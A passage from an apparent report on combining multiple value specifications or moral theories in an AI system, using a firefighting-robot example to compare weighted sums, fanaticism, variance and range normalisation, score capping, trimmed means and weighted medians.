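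An unlikely specification also loses its influence if its credence is low enough relative to its stakes. This is the usual response to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with twice the money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal gives the promise any probability above zero, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet the choice with the higher expected value.

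Pascal can reply that a promise becomes less believable as it gets bigger. If the probability falls faster than the reward rises, a bigger offer has a lower expected value. The same applies to value specifications. Suppose a theory comes in versions with stakes of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the mildest has a credence of 0.01. If each version has a hundredth of the credence of the one before, they add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on to the expected value, and the total stays below 0.12. If each has half the credence of the one before, they add 0.1, 0.5, 2.5 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

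Baker compares a theory with extreme stakes to the mugger but argues that this reply works less well against the theory. Pascal has evidence about muggers, and a lying mugger explains what he sees much better than one with godlike powers. MacAskill and colleagues count a moral theory with all its stakes multiplied by 1,000 as a distinct theory, which they call an amplification of the original. The amplified theory forbids and permits the same acts for the same reasons and is just as simple, so the usual ways of comparing moral theories don't favour either one. Only a raw intuition about how much morality matters could separate them.

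Some philosophers hold that people may ignore any possibility they know to be false, and Pascal presumably knows that the mugger is lying. Baker replies that nobody knows that every amplification is false. Someone who rejects a theory for being exactly 1,000 times too extreme would also have rejected one that was 999.9999 times too extreme, and would have been wrong if that one were true. A belief with so little margin for error isn't knowledge. This doesn't show that the amplifications deserve much credence. Their credences must eventually become small because all the credences have to sum to 1, and a designer could make them fall fast enough to keep extreme theories from deciding the outcome. But choosing the rate for that reason would be working backwards from the desired answer.

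### Infinite and unbounded stakes

Some theories seem to require infinite scores. If killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the benefits, it is natural to score it at minus infinity. Any positive credence times infinity is still infinity, so a credence of one in a trillion has the same effect as a credence of one half. An option may also be infinitely good according to one unlikely theory and infinitely bad according to another, which makes its total infinity minus infinity, an undefined quantity. Baker thinks many people should give some credence to theories of both kinds for every option they have, in which case the weighted sum can't be used to rank any of them. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, treats this as a separate problem from domination. With infinite scores the calculation gives no answer, whereas with large finite ones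 it gives an answer that many people find absurd.

One patch is to subtract the probability of an infinitely bad result from the probability of an infinitely good one, and choose the option with the largest difference. Baker objects that finite results then stop mattering. The rule would rank a near certainty of enormous suffering, with a minuscule chance of infinite good and an even smaller chance of infinite harm, above a guarantee of astronomical but finite happiness. In some number systems, infinity minus infinity is zero and half of infinity is less than the whole. These systems make the totals well defined, but a theory with infinite stakes still outweighs every theory with finite stakes.

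De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, for an idealised agent, banning infinite scores isn't enough. The agent sends a number to an unknown environment, which sends a number back, and the agent's utility depends on the reply. The agent gives some probability to every rule a computer program could follow that fits the replies so far. These probabilities may shrink quickly from one program to the next, but each must stay above a positive limit that a computer could calculate.

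De Blanc considers the largest reply that any of the first $n$ programs would give. For any function that a computer can calculate, this number exceeds the function's value at infinitely many $n$. The proof uses these programs to construct a series of hypotheses under which the utility rises faster than the probability falls. Infinitely many of them contribute at least 1, or at most −1, to the expected utility, so the sum never settles on a value, even though every individual outcome has a finite utility. If a computer can calculate the agent's utility function, its expected utilities therefore converge only if the function is bounded above and below.

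*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, and is unbounded both above and below in a way that a computer can detect, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc lists several remedies. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on the world and not just on its perceptions, although convergence would then depend on the particular function. Some utility functions that no computer can calculate also have finite expected values. The simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges.

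De Blanc's agent has only one utility function and is uncertain about the world, but the result still matters for a pool of specifications. If an option's expected score is undefined under one specification, its weighted total is undefined too, however low the credence in that specification. A designer who gives a credence of 0.0001 to an unbounded specification could therefore be unable to use any of the others.

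### Longer menus and open pools

The robot has only two rooms to choose from, but a more capable system might compare thousands of plans, and an unlikely specification might score any of them very highly or very badly. Utilitarianism scores the robot's options by the expected number of deaths. Its worst score is −3, when everyone is lost, so its stakes can never exceed 3, whatever plans the robot considers. At a credence of 0.01, deontology will defeat utilitarianism's top-ranked plan if it scores any other plan more than 297 points higher. If deontology's scores have no such limit, a longer list of plans makes it more likely that one of them exceeds that margin.

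Adding specifications to the pool carries a similar risk, because each new one may have larger stakes than those already there. The risk is greater if other people can add them. Suppose a city builds a robot's pool by surveying 1,000 residents, each of whom scores the options and receives a credence of 0.001. A resident who disagrees with all the others can prevail by entering stakes more than 999 times the others' average. The weighted sum is the same whether that resident believes the matter is that serious or has worked out that large enough scores will win. If another resident does the same for the opposite side, the one who enters the larger stakes wins. The proof that the weighted sum is Pascalian also shows how to manipulate it, since it explains which scores to enter for any credence, however small.

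### Is domination a mistake?

Szabo and colleagues regard the robot's choice as a defect. They want a machine to have several theories because a society contains several moral outlooks, but under the weighted sum, a theory with hardly any support can determine the choice on its own. They think this defeats the democratic purpose of including several theories, and that the public is unlikely to accept a machine that may ignore what nearly everyone believes. They argue that the rule is too sensitive to the theories' scores and not sensitive enough to their credences. This objection mainly concerns credences taken from a survey.

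Some critics reject domination even when the credences are probabilities. Their "piousness objection" concerns a woman living a happy secular life who wants to do what is best for herself. She divides almost all her credence among three ordinary accounts of well-being, but gives 0.0001 to a strict religion that promises its followers infinite happiness. If she follows the weighted sum, patched to handle infinite scores, she should give up her way of life and try to adopt beliefs she is almost certain are false. In ordinary decision theory she could refuse, because someone who won't gamble everything on a tiny chance of heaven doesn't value heaven infinitely. She can't refuse on those grounds under the weighted sum, because it takes the value of heaven from the religion rather than from her.

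Makins finds the same fault in the rule. He proposes asking how much the person would desire an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. A woman with a limited desire for heaven would then no longer have to convert. For a machine, somebody would have to specify how strong these desires are, and the designer would have to keep them within reasonable limits.

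But Makins also treats domination and sensitivity to stakes as inseparable. People respond to stakes when they wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash. In his example, a lottery winner can donate to a malaria charity or help close relatives. An impartial theory, with a credence of 0.4, scores the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10. A theory of special obligations, with a credence of 0.6, scores them at 40 and 60. Weighted by credence, the charity wins by 424 to 40, which seems reasonable. It would still win narrowly if the credence in the impartial theory were 0.02. Anyone who accepts the result at 0.4 but rejects it at 0.02 has to choose a credence in between at which attention to stakes becomes fanaticism, and the formula doesn't provide one.

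*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) is the best-known defence of following large stakes however small their probability. Wilkinson considers uncertainty about facts and assumes a single account of value in which every additional happy life counts equally. In his example, someone has $2,000 to donate. Giving it to a charity that distributes bed nets will certainly save one life. Giving it to research into computing with an exotic form of matter has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Even if that chance is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, the research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson shares the intuition that funding the research is the wrong choice, but he argues that rejecting it leads to worse problems.

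Wilkinson's simplest argument, which he takes from Nicholas Beckstead, starts with one life saved for certain. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better. If the probability then falls to 0.999999², a vastly larger number of lives would seem to make up for that too. Each step seems acceptable on its own. But after about 4.6 million steps the probability of saving anyone is below 1%, and further steps can make it as small as one likes. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that at some point no increase in the number of lives can make up for a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of success. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find this easy to accept.

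He later argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let minute differences in probability outweigh astronomical differences in value. He adds that their choices may depend on events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He gives little weight to the intuition against fanaticism because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

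Not all of this carries over to uncertainty about values. Bradley Monton, another philosopher, objects that a person lives only once and won't make enough long-shot bets for one to pay off. Wilkinson replies that the world contains many people making many such bets, and some of them will succeed. That may be true of separate research projects, but if a moral theory is false, every bet on it fails. The argument from small steps doesn't depend on repetition, so it applies equally to credences in theories and probabilities of outcomes, if the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated the same way.

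Philosophers still disagree about fanaticism. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome can be made better or worse. It acknowledges that a positive case for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious premises. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) defends the common-sense view against recent arguments for fanaticism.

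Wilkinson can take his numbers for granted because he counts lives, so ten billion lives are worth exactly ten billion times as much as one. Deontology's stakes of 9,000 in the robot case have a weaker basis. Szabo and colleagues assume that the robot's theories already share a common scale, but they describe deontology's scores as a numerical proxy for the force of its obligations and base their size on similar examples in the literature. If they had divided both scores by 100, to −100 and −10, deontology's own preferences would not have changed. But its stakes would have been 90, just short of the 99 it needs, and the robot would have broken down the door on the left.

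## Putting different specifications on one scale

The formula for the weighted sum shows why a change of units can send the robot to a different room. If a designer replaces a specification's scores $V_i$ with $kV_i + c$, its contribution to the credence-weighted sum becomes

$$p_i\,\big(kV_i(a) + c\big) = (k\,p_i)\,V_i(a) + p_i c$$

The constant adds the same amount to every option, so it can't affect the choice. The factor $k$ has the same effect as multiplying the credence by $k$. A designer who divides deontology's scores by 100 has in effect cut its credence from 0.01 to 0.0001. The claim that one specification has higher stakes than another is meaningless until somebody fixes $k$ for every specification.

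Differences between scores are meaningful within a single specification. If a specification ranks option B equal to a coin toss between A and C, then B's score is halfway between theirs, whatever the units. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, point out that this doesn't extend to comparisons between people. If Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, their preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that hers is twice as strong as his.

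The problem remains even when two theories agree about what matters. Makins describes someone who is sure that healthcare should give extra weight to patients who are worse off, but unsure how much. Each candidate weighting still has its own arbitrary unit, so the sum may recommend different treatments depending on which units are chosen.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Reward functions that a system infers from behaviour have the same gap. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, a reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee explains this perfectly, and so do rewards of 1,000 and 0.

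People choose less consistently when they care less, but how often they make mistakes is not enough to determine how strong their preferences are, because it also depends on how careful they are. A common model assumes that a person picks option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where $R(a)$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If someone chooses tea over another drink 88% of the time, $\beta$ times the difference in reward is about 2. The difference could be 2 with $\beta = 1$, or 20 with $\beta = 0.1$. A designer can set $\beta$ to 1 for everyone, but a careless person with strong preferences will then look like a careful person with weak ones.

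Standard tools for comparing reward functions can't put them on one scale, because they are designed to ignore scale. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), for example, removes certain differences that can't affect which policy is best, then calculates a distance from the correlation between what is left of the two functions. The distance between a reward function and the same function multiplied by 1,000 is zero. This is sensible if an agent will use only one of them, since it would behave the same way with either. But the two would have very different effects on a weighted sum.

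### A shared anchor

One way to fix the scale is to find two options, A and B, and assume that two specifications agree on how much better A is than B. The designer then multiplies specification $j$'s scores by

$$k = \frac{V_i(A) - V_i(B)}{V_j(A) - V_j(B)}$$

so that both specifications give this pair the same difference.

This works best when the specifications disagree about only one thing. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts each animal as half a human. The natural anchor is the value of a human life. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals then scores 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second, while an empty world scores 0 on both. The second theory has higher stakes because it counts more beings.

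The firefighting robot's two theories have less in common. Suppose leaving one person to die when nobody else needs help is equally bad under both. The utilitarian score for this loss is 1. If the deontological score is 900, the designer divides all the deontological scores by 900, which lowers deontology's stakes from 9,000 to 10, and the robot goes left. If the deontological score is 50, the stakes fall only to 180, still above the 99 required for the robot to go right.

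Two theories can also agree in more than one case, with each case giving a different exchange rate between their units. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Utilitarianism counts years of life, while a prioritarian theory, which gives more weight to people who are worse off, counts the square root of each person's total years. If the women are the same age, both theories value saving both twice as much as saving one, so the value of saving one could be used to set the exchange rate, but that rate depends on their age. If they are 16, saving one is worth 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the values are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

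The choice of anchor can also decide which theory dominates. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. If the designer matches their scales in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real decision about population, because it sums the welfare of billions of people while average utilitarianism takes the mean. Matching them in a world of 10<sup>100</sup> people would make average utilitarianism dominate instead.

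### Uncertainty about the scale

MacAskill and colleagues argue that there is a single scale of choiceworthiness independent of any one theory. They therefore count an amplified theory, which ranks options the same way but assigns them higher stakes, as distinct from the original. The question of scale then becomes how much credence to give each version. Their example is Sophie, who used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She may have decided that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. Both changes leave her with the same preferences, but the second gives her decisions higher stakes.

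A designer could therefore spread credence over several possible scales. But if the designer has views only about the ratio between two theories' stakes, the average depends on which theory's units are held fixed. Suppose deontology's stakes in the robot's choice are equally likely to be 9 times or 9,000 times those of utilitarianism. In utilitarian units, deontology's stakes average 4,504.5. Weighted by credence, that is about 45 for deontology against 0.99 for utilitarianism, so the robot goes right. In deontological units, utilitarianism's stakes are either 1/9 or 1/9,000, which average about 0.056. Weighted by credence, that is about 0.055 for utilitarianism against 0.01 for deontology, so the robot goes left.

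MacAskill and colleagues' reply to infinite stakes has the same weakness. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, but he gives a little credence to an absolute ban on lying. They keep the ban's units fixed and consider two versions of utilitarianism, one that agrees with the ban on the value of saving a life and one that agrees with it on the badness of a lie. If Doug has more than 1/99 as much credence in the second version as in the ban, the sum favours lying. If they had instead kept utilitarianism's units fixed and varied the ban's, any credence in the version of the ban with an infinite penalty would have stopped him from lying.

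### Giving every specification the same range

Another approach is to stop looking for the true scale and give every specification equal influence. Range normalisation rescales each one so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1:

$$N_i(a) = \frac{V_i(a) - \min_b V_i(b)}{\max_b V_i(b) - \min_b V_i(b)}$$

Lockhart defended a principle of this kind by analogy with elections, which count every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that nobody can be unfair to a theory. If a theory has little at stake in a decision, its scores should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories that share a scale. But if there is no fact about how two theories compare, a designer still needs a way to decide, and a rule that favours neither seems better than one that happens to favour one.

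Range normalisation also limits each specification's influence. A specification with credence $p$ now contributes between 0 and $p$ to every option's total, so it can change the gap between any two options by at most $p$. Deontology, with a credence of 0.01, can reverse the robot's choice only if the rooms' utilitarian scores differ by less than about 1% of utilitarianism's range.

### Giving every specification the same variance

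Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that normalising variance does more to give every theory an equal say. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, $\sigma_i$. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of specification $i$'s scores over $n$ options, then

$$Z_i(a) = \frac{V_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_a \big(V_i(a) - \mu_i\big)^2}$$

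The system then chooses the option with the highest $\sum_i p_i Z_i(a)$, a method also known as variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman adapted it to agents that learn by trial and error.

The range of a theory's scores can mislead because it doesn't reflect how the scores are distributed between the extremes. For example, one theory might score five of ten options at 1 and five at 0, while another scores one at 1, one at 0 and the other eight close to 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but the first makes large distinctions between many pairs of options, while the second does so only when a pair includes one of its two extreme options. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22. After variance normalisation, the first theory's scores span 2 units and the second's about 4.5, so the second has more influence in the few comparisons where its scores differ widely.

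MacAskill and colleagues give a more formal reason for equalizing variances. A specification that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so one can measure a specification's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. With two options, scores of −4 and 1 are five times as far from equality as scores of 3 and 4. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing the distances also equalizes the variances.

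The other reason is based on the idea of voting power. If we have no idea how credence will be divided among the specifications, adding a tiny amount of credence to one of them will, on average, slightly improve the final choice by that specification's scores. Cotton-Barratt proved that variance normalisation is the only method that makes this improvement the same for every specification.

When there are only two options, stakes have no effect under either method. Range normalisation always gives the options scores of 1 and 0, and variance normalisation always gives them 1 and −1. The robot's totals for the left and right rooms are 0.99 and 0.01 under range normalisation, and 0.98 and −0.98 under variance normalisation. It therefore goes left, and would still do so if deontology's original stakes were a billion. This is the same as choosing the option most likely to be right, the rule that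 led Ursula's choices round in a circle.

### An option nobody wants

Adding a third option can make the unlikely theory determine the choice again. The following example is original to this report. Suppose the robot could also open a gas valve and cause an explosion that kills about a thousand people nearby. This option scores −1,000 under utilitarianism and −11,000 under deontology, so it is the worst option under both theories.

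The scores for the two rooms haven't changed, but the valve raises the standard deviation of utilitarianism's scores from 0.5 to about 471, so the gap of 1 between the rooms shrinks to about 0.002 standard deviations. Deontology's standard deviation hardly changes, from 4,500 to about 4,497, so its gap stays at about 2 standard deviations.

| Option | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Weighted total |
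|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 0.708 | −0.593 | 0.695 |
| Right room | 0.706 | 1.408 | 0.713 |
| Gas valve | −1.414 | −0.815 | −1.408 |

The robot now goes right, although it would never open the valve. Deontology contributes 0.020 in favour of the right room, and utilitarianism contributes 0.002 in favour of the left. Range normalisation gives the same result, with contributions of 0.009 and 0.001. In this example, a credence of just over 0.1% would be enough for deontology to prevail under either method, compared with about 0.011% without normalisation. A more destructive valve would lower the necessary credence further.

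If the unwanted option scored −3 on utilitarianism and −1,000,000 on deontology, deontology's gap would shrink instead, and the robot would go left. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the outcome by adding one that nobody will choose.

A designer could try removing every option that all the specifications rank below some other option. This would remove the valve. But if deontology scored the valve at −999, one point above the right room, the valve would stay on the list, and the robot would still go right.

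*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay on normalising utility functions, reports that any normalisation method has the same problem as these two formulas if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one specification decide everything. Such a method also can't be immune to lying.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that removing an option nobody would choose may change which option is best. A common objection is that this allows tactical voting, to which they reply that a theory can't misreport its scores. That reply is weaker if the specifications come from a survey. Range normalisation does stop a resident from winning by entering enormous stakes, since one person in 1,000 can change the gap between two plans by at most 0.001. But someone whose honest scores for three plans are 1, 0.9 and 0 can still enter 1, 0 and 0 to hurt the second plan.

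### Copies of an option

The variance also depends on what counts as a separate option. MacAskill and colleagues give this example:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Now suppose there are two ways of doing D, with no morally relevant difference between them. If each counts as an option, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so normalising again will shrink Theory 2's scores more than Theory 1's. With credences of 0.39 in Theory 1 and 0.61 in Theory 2, D has the highest total before the split and A has the highest total after it. (Range normalisation doesn't have this problem, because a copy can't change the best or worst score.)

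Their solution is to use a measure, which gives each option a weight, with the weights summing to 1. If D has a weight of 0.25 and the designer splits it in two, each half might get 0.125, and the variances stay at 54. The mean and variance are now weighted averages:

$$\mu_i = \sum_a m(a)V_i(a), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \sum_a m(a)\big(V_i(a) - \mu_i\big)^2$$

But somebody has to choose the weights, and Tarsney (2019) doubts that there is any natural way to do so without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. His objection is to the Borda rule, which scores options by rank alone, but MacAskill and colleagues intend the same measure for both methods.

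In the robot's case, the winning theory depends on the weights. Deontology wins if the gas valve has a weight of one third, but utilitarianism wins again if that weight is below about 0.25% and the two rooms share the rest equally. A designer could justify such a tiny weight by arguing that opening the valve isn't a serious option, but would then have to decide how serious each option is before the calculation can begin.

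### Normalising once over all possible options

The obvious way to stop extra options from changing the scale is to normalise once over every possible option instead of separately for each decision. The valve would then be included whether or not the robot could reach it. Each specification would have one fixed scale, and removing an unchosen option would never change the best choice among the rest.

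But once the scales are fixed, the method is still a weighted sum, so the same condition for domination applies. Deontology determines the choice whenever the gap between its scores for the rooms is more than 99 times utilitarianism's gap, with each gap measured in that theory's own standard deviations. Over all possible options, utilitarianism's scores would range from disasters that kill billions to rescues that save billions, so one death would be a very small part of its scale. Under deontology, abandoning the person in plain sight might still rank among the worst things the robot could do.

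MacAskill and colleagues give an extreme example of range normalisation, in which Sophie could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. After normalisation, lying is as bad on the second theory as condemning the 10 billion is on the first. Under this method, she should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%. Range normalisation still limits each specification's influence, but that limit doesn't prevent this result when the options differ by even less on the other specification.

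They use the case to argue for variance over range, since the ban puts nearly all options into two groups. Variance normalisation would shrink its scale relative to utilitarianism's, but how much depends on the measure over all possible options, which nobody knows how to specify. Range normalisation can't handle unbounded specifications, because they have no best or worst score. They can have a variance, but only if the measure gives extreme options small enough weights.

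MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise within each decision, mainly because a person can at least estimate the spread of the options in front of her. A designer could compromise by calculating every scale from a fixed set of test situations. The robot's scales would then no longer depend on whether it had noticed the gas valve, though they would still depend on whether the designer's tests included gas explosions. Developers who standardise several rewards over a batch of a language model's responses also calculate scales from a chosen set of options, but that set changes with each batch.

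### Real differences in stakes

Even with a perfect set of options, equal influence may be the wrong goal. Baker imagines someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries have demanding duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches taking it easy. What she does with her money and time matters enormously if Singer is right and hardly at all if Dudeism is right. She should presumably devote much more to charity than to bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence.

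MacAskill and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a man they call Meursault, who gradually loses his moral beliefs. He stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. He seems to think that less and less matters. But if normalisation measured how much is really at stake, each value he gave up would make the remaining ones more important, until he gave up the last one and nothing mattered.

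The same thing could happen to an AI system whose pool includes a nearly indifferent reward function. Scores of 5.000 and 5.001 become −1 and 1 after variance normalisation, just like scores of 0 and 1 million. If the difference of 0.001 is an error in the learned reward, normalisation gives that error as much influence as a strong preference. If the two scores are equal, their standard deviation is zero, so the formula can't rescale them. MacAskill and colleagues leave such scores unchanged, so the specification has no influence.

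Baker grants that normalisation avoids fanaticism, but thinks it gives up too much, because paying attention to stakes was the reason for using the weighted sum. The definition given by Szabo and colleagues supports him on the first point. A method is fanatical only if it lets an unlikely theory take over every set of actions, and with two actions neither kind of normalisation lets a minority overrule an otherwise unanimous pool. But an unlikely theory can still take over some sets of actions, as in the gas valve example, so per-decision normalisation can disregard stakes in one decision and let a theory with a credence of 1% prevail in the next.

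MacAskill and colleagues can reply that they recommend variance normalisation only for theories with no common scale. When theories share a scale, the designer should keep their relative stakes and normalise them as a group. The two utilitarian theories that disagree about animals would form a group. The theory that counts animals would keep its higher stakes within it, and the group as a whole would have the same variance as an unrelated theory. If Singer's view and Dudeism share a scale, this procedure preserves the difference between them. But the weighted sum still applies within each group, so an unlikely theory with large enough stakes can outweigh the others on its scale.

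## Capping, trimming and taking the median

Normalisation weakens an extreme specification by changing its units. A designer who trusts the common scale can instead keep the units and limit the effect of extreme scores or tiny credences on the result. The designer might cap the scores, ignore the least likely specifications, trim the highest and lowest scores, or replace the sum with a median. Any of these rules can send the firefighting robot to the room on the left, but each discards information that could matter in other cases.

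### Capping the scores

A function is bounded if its values never rise above one fixed number or fall below another. Baker considers passing every score through a bounded function before multiplying by the credences, and gives this example:

$$U(x) = 100\tanh\left(\frac{x}{100}\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has an S-shaped graph, so $U(x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is near 0 but levels off at 100 and −100. In the robot example, deontology's scores of −10,000 and −1,000 both become almost exactly −100, while utilitarianism's −1 and −2 hardly change. The totals are about −1.99 for the left room and −2.98 for the right, so the robot goes left. The function can also handle infinite scores, because minus infinity becomes −100.

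The cap has to be low enough. If 10,000 replaced 100 in both places in the formula, deontology's scores would become about −7,616 and −997. Deontology would then contribute 66 in favour of the right room, and the robot would go right.

The effect of a cap also depends on where zero is set. Adding 5,000 to both of deontology's scores doesn't change the choice under an ordinary weighted sum. But it makes the scores −5,000 and 4,000, which the original cap reduces to −100 and 100. Deontology then contributes 0.01 × 200 = 2 in favour of the right room, which outweighs utilitarianism's 0.99 for the left.

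A cap can also hide real differences in stakes. Baker gives an example with two theories that have nearly equal credences:

| Option | Theory 1 (0.49) | Theory 2 (0.51) | Weighted sum | Weighted sum after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Second | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

The choice is very important under both theories, but the stakes are ten times higher under Theory 1, and Baker thinks the first option is intuitively right. After capping, the best option under each theory scores 100, so the slightly more likely theory determines the choice. A higher cap would fix this case, but the same problem would arise with larger scores.

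MacAskill and colleagues object that bounded functions make a decision depend on facts about the past. The robot's utilitarian scores count only deaths in this building. Suppose they counted every death by fire in the city this year, and 300 people had already died. The scores would be −301 and −302, and the cap would shrink the gap between them from 1 to about 0.01. The earlier deaths would therefore reduce the weight given to the people in the two rooms. A theory with a credence of 0.01 could then overrule utilitarianism with stakes of about 1 instead of 99, provided its own scores were close to zero.

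### Ignoring small credences

A designer could instead treat any credence below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of 0.02, the robot drops deontology and goes left. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same treatment for unlikely events in a 1714 letter.

Ignoring specifications with low credences is a problem because those credences depend on how finely the designer divides the pool. Suppose the robot ignores every specification with a credence below 0.01, and utilitarianism comes in 100 versions that differ slightly over how to count injuries. If each version has a credence of 0.0099, the robot ignores all of them and keeps deontology, even though their credences total 0.99. Likewise, if a city gives each of 1,000 residents' specifications a credence of 0.001, the robot ignores all of them.

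Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise the same objection to ignoring unlikely outcomes. Ten more years of happy life might be treated as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as many slightly different outcomes that are each unlikely enough to ignore. Instead of ignoring unlikely outcomes, they propose ignoring a gamble's best and worst outcomes, up to a fixed probability at each end, except to break ties. They call this tail discounting. Dividing an outcome into similar versions then makes little difference, because the versions stay next to each other when outcomes are ranked from best to worst.

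Both approaches still disregard some serious risks. Baker cites an objection about a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny but has a tiny probability of doom. Someone who ignores the tiny probability will treat the lottery as a free penny. Similarly, a robot that ignores deontology would commit any wrong, however grave under deontology, for a tiny gain in expected lives.

### The trimmed mean

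Szabo and colleagues trim theories in much the same way as tail discounting trims outcomes. Their procedure, the $k$-trimmed mean, has five steps:

1. Choose a number $k$ that is at least 0 and less than 0.5.
2. Take one option and list the theories by the score they give it, from lowest to highest.
3. Remove theories from the bottom of the list, stopping before their total credence exceeds $k$. Do the same from the top.
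4. Multiply each remaining score by its theory's credence and add the results.
5. Repeat this for every option and choose the one with the highest total.

Suppose the robot uses a $k$ of 0.1. For the left room, the list is −10,000 from deontology and −1 from utilitarianism. Deontology's credence is only 0.01, so the robot removes its score. Utilitarianism's credence is 0.99, which is above 0.1, so its score stays. The robot does the same for the right room. This leaves −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left.

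Szabo and colleagues report these trimmed means as −1 and −2, but their formal definition gives −0.99 and −1.98, because it doesn't scale the remaining credences back up to 1. The robot goes left either way, but rescaling can change the choice when trimming removes more credence from one option than from another. Suppose three theories with credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 score option A at 10, 0 and 20, and option B at 9, 8 and 8.5. When $k$ is 0.1, only the first theory remains for A, while the first and third remain for B. Without rescaling, A gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 and B gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 8.5 = 8.05, so B wins. With rescaling, A gets 10 and B gets about 8.94, so A wins. Rescaling seems better, since without it a removed theory counts as if it had scored the option zero.

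Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is fanatical at every credence above $k$ and at no others. A theory with more credence than $k$ can never be trimmed, so it can prevail if its scores are large enough. With $k$ at 0.1, deontology has no influence on the robot at a credence of 0.1. At a credence of 0.11, its scores count in full and the robot obeys it, because the totals are about −1,101 for the left room and −112 for the right.

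The protection up to $k$ is also weaker than it may sound, because proving that a method isn't fanatical only requires finding one pool that unlikely theories can't take over. The proof uses a pool with a single theory, which keeps most of the credence when others are added. Its score is always in the untrimmed middle, and trimming removes all the added theories.

Trimming protects other pools less well. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.89 in utilitarianism, 0.01 in deontology and 0.1 in a third theory that scores both rooms at −20,000 because it regards any fire as a catastrophe. With $k$ at 0.1, the robot removes the third theory from the bottom of both lists. It can't also remove deontology, because the total credence removed would then be 0.11, which exceeds $k$. The left room then gets −100.89 and the right room −11.78, so the robot goes right. The third theory is indifferent between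 the rooms, but its extreme scores use up the whole trimming allowance and leave deontology in control.

### The weighted median

Szabo and colleagues' other proposed method is to choose the option with the highest weighted median. An option's weighted median is the score with at most half the credence on lower scores and at most half on higher ones. If two scores qualify, the median is their average. In the robot's case, utilitarianism has more than half the credence, so the medians are its scores, −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, and the robot goes left.

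The median is what remains after trimming as much as possible from both ends, and it isn't fanatical at any credence below one half. Szabo and colleagues adapted it from a voting method in which voters grade the candidates and the one with the highest median grade wins. This makes it a natural choice when the credences come from a survey. If one resident in 1,000 enters enormous scores, a plan's median moves only about as far as the next score in ranked order, whereas under the weighted sum that resident would decide the outcome.

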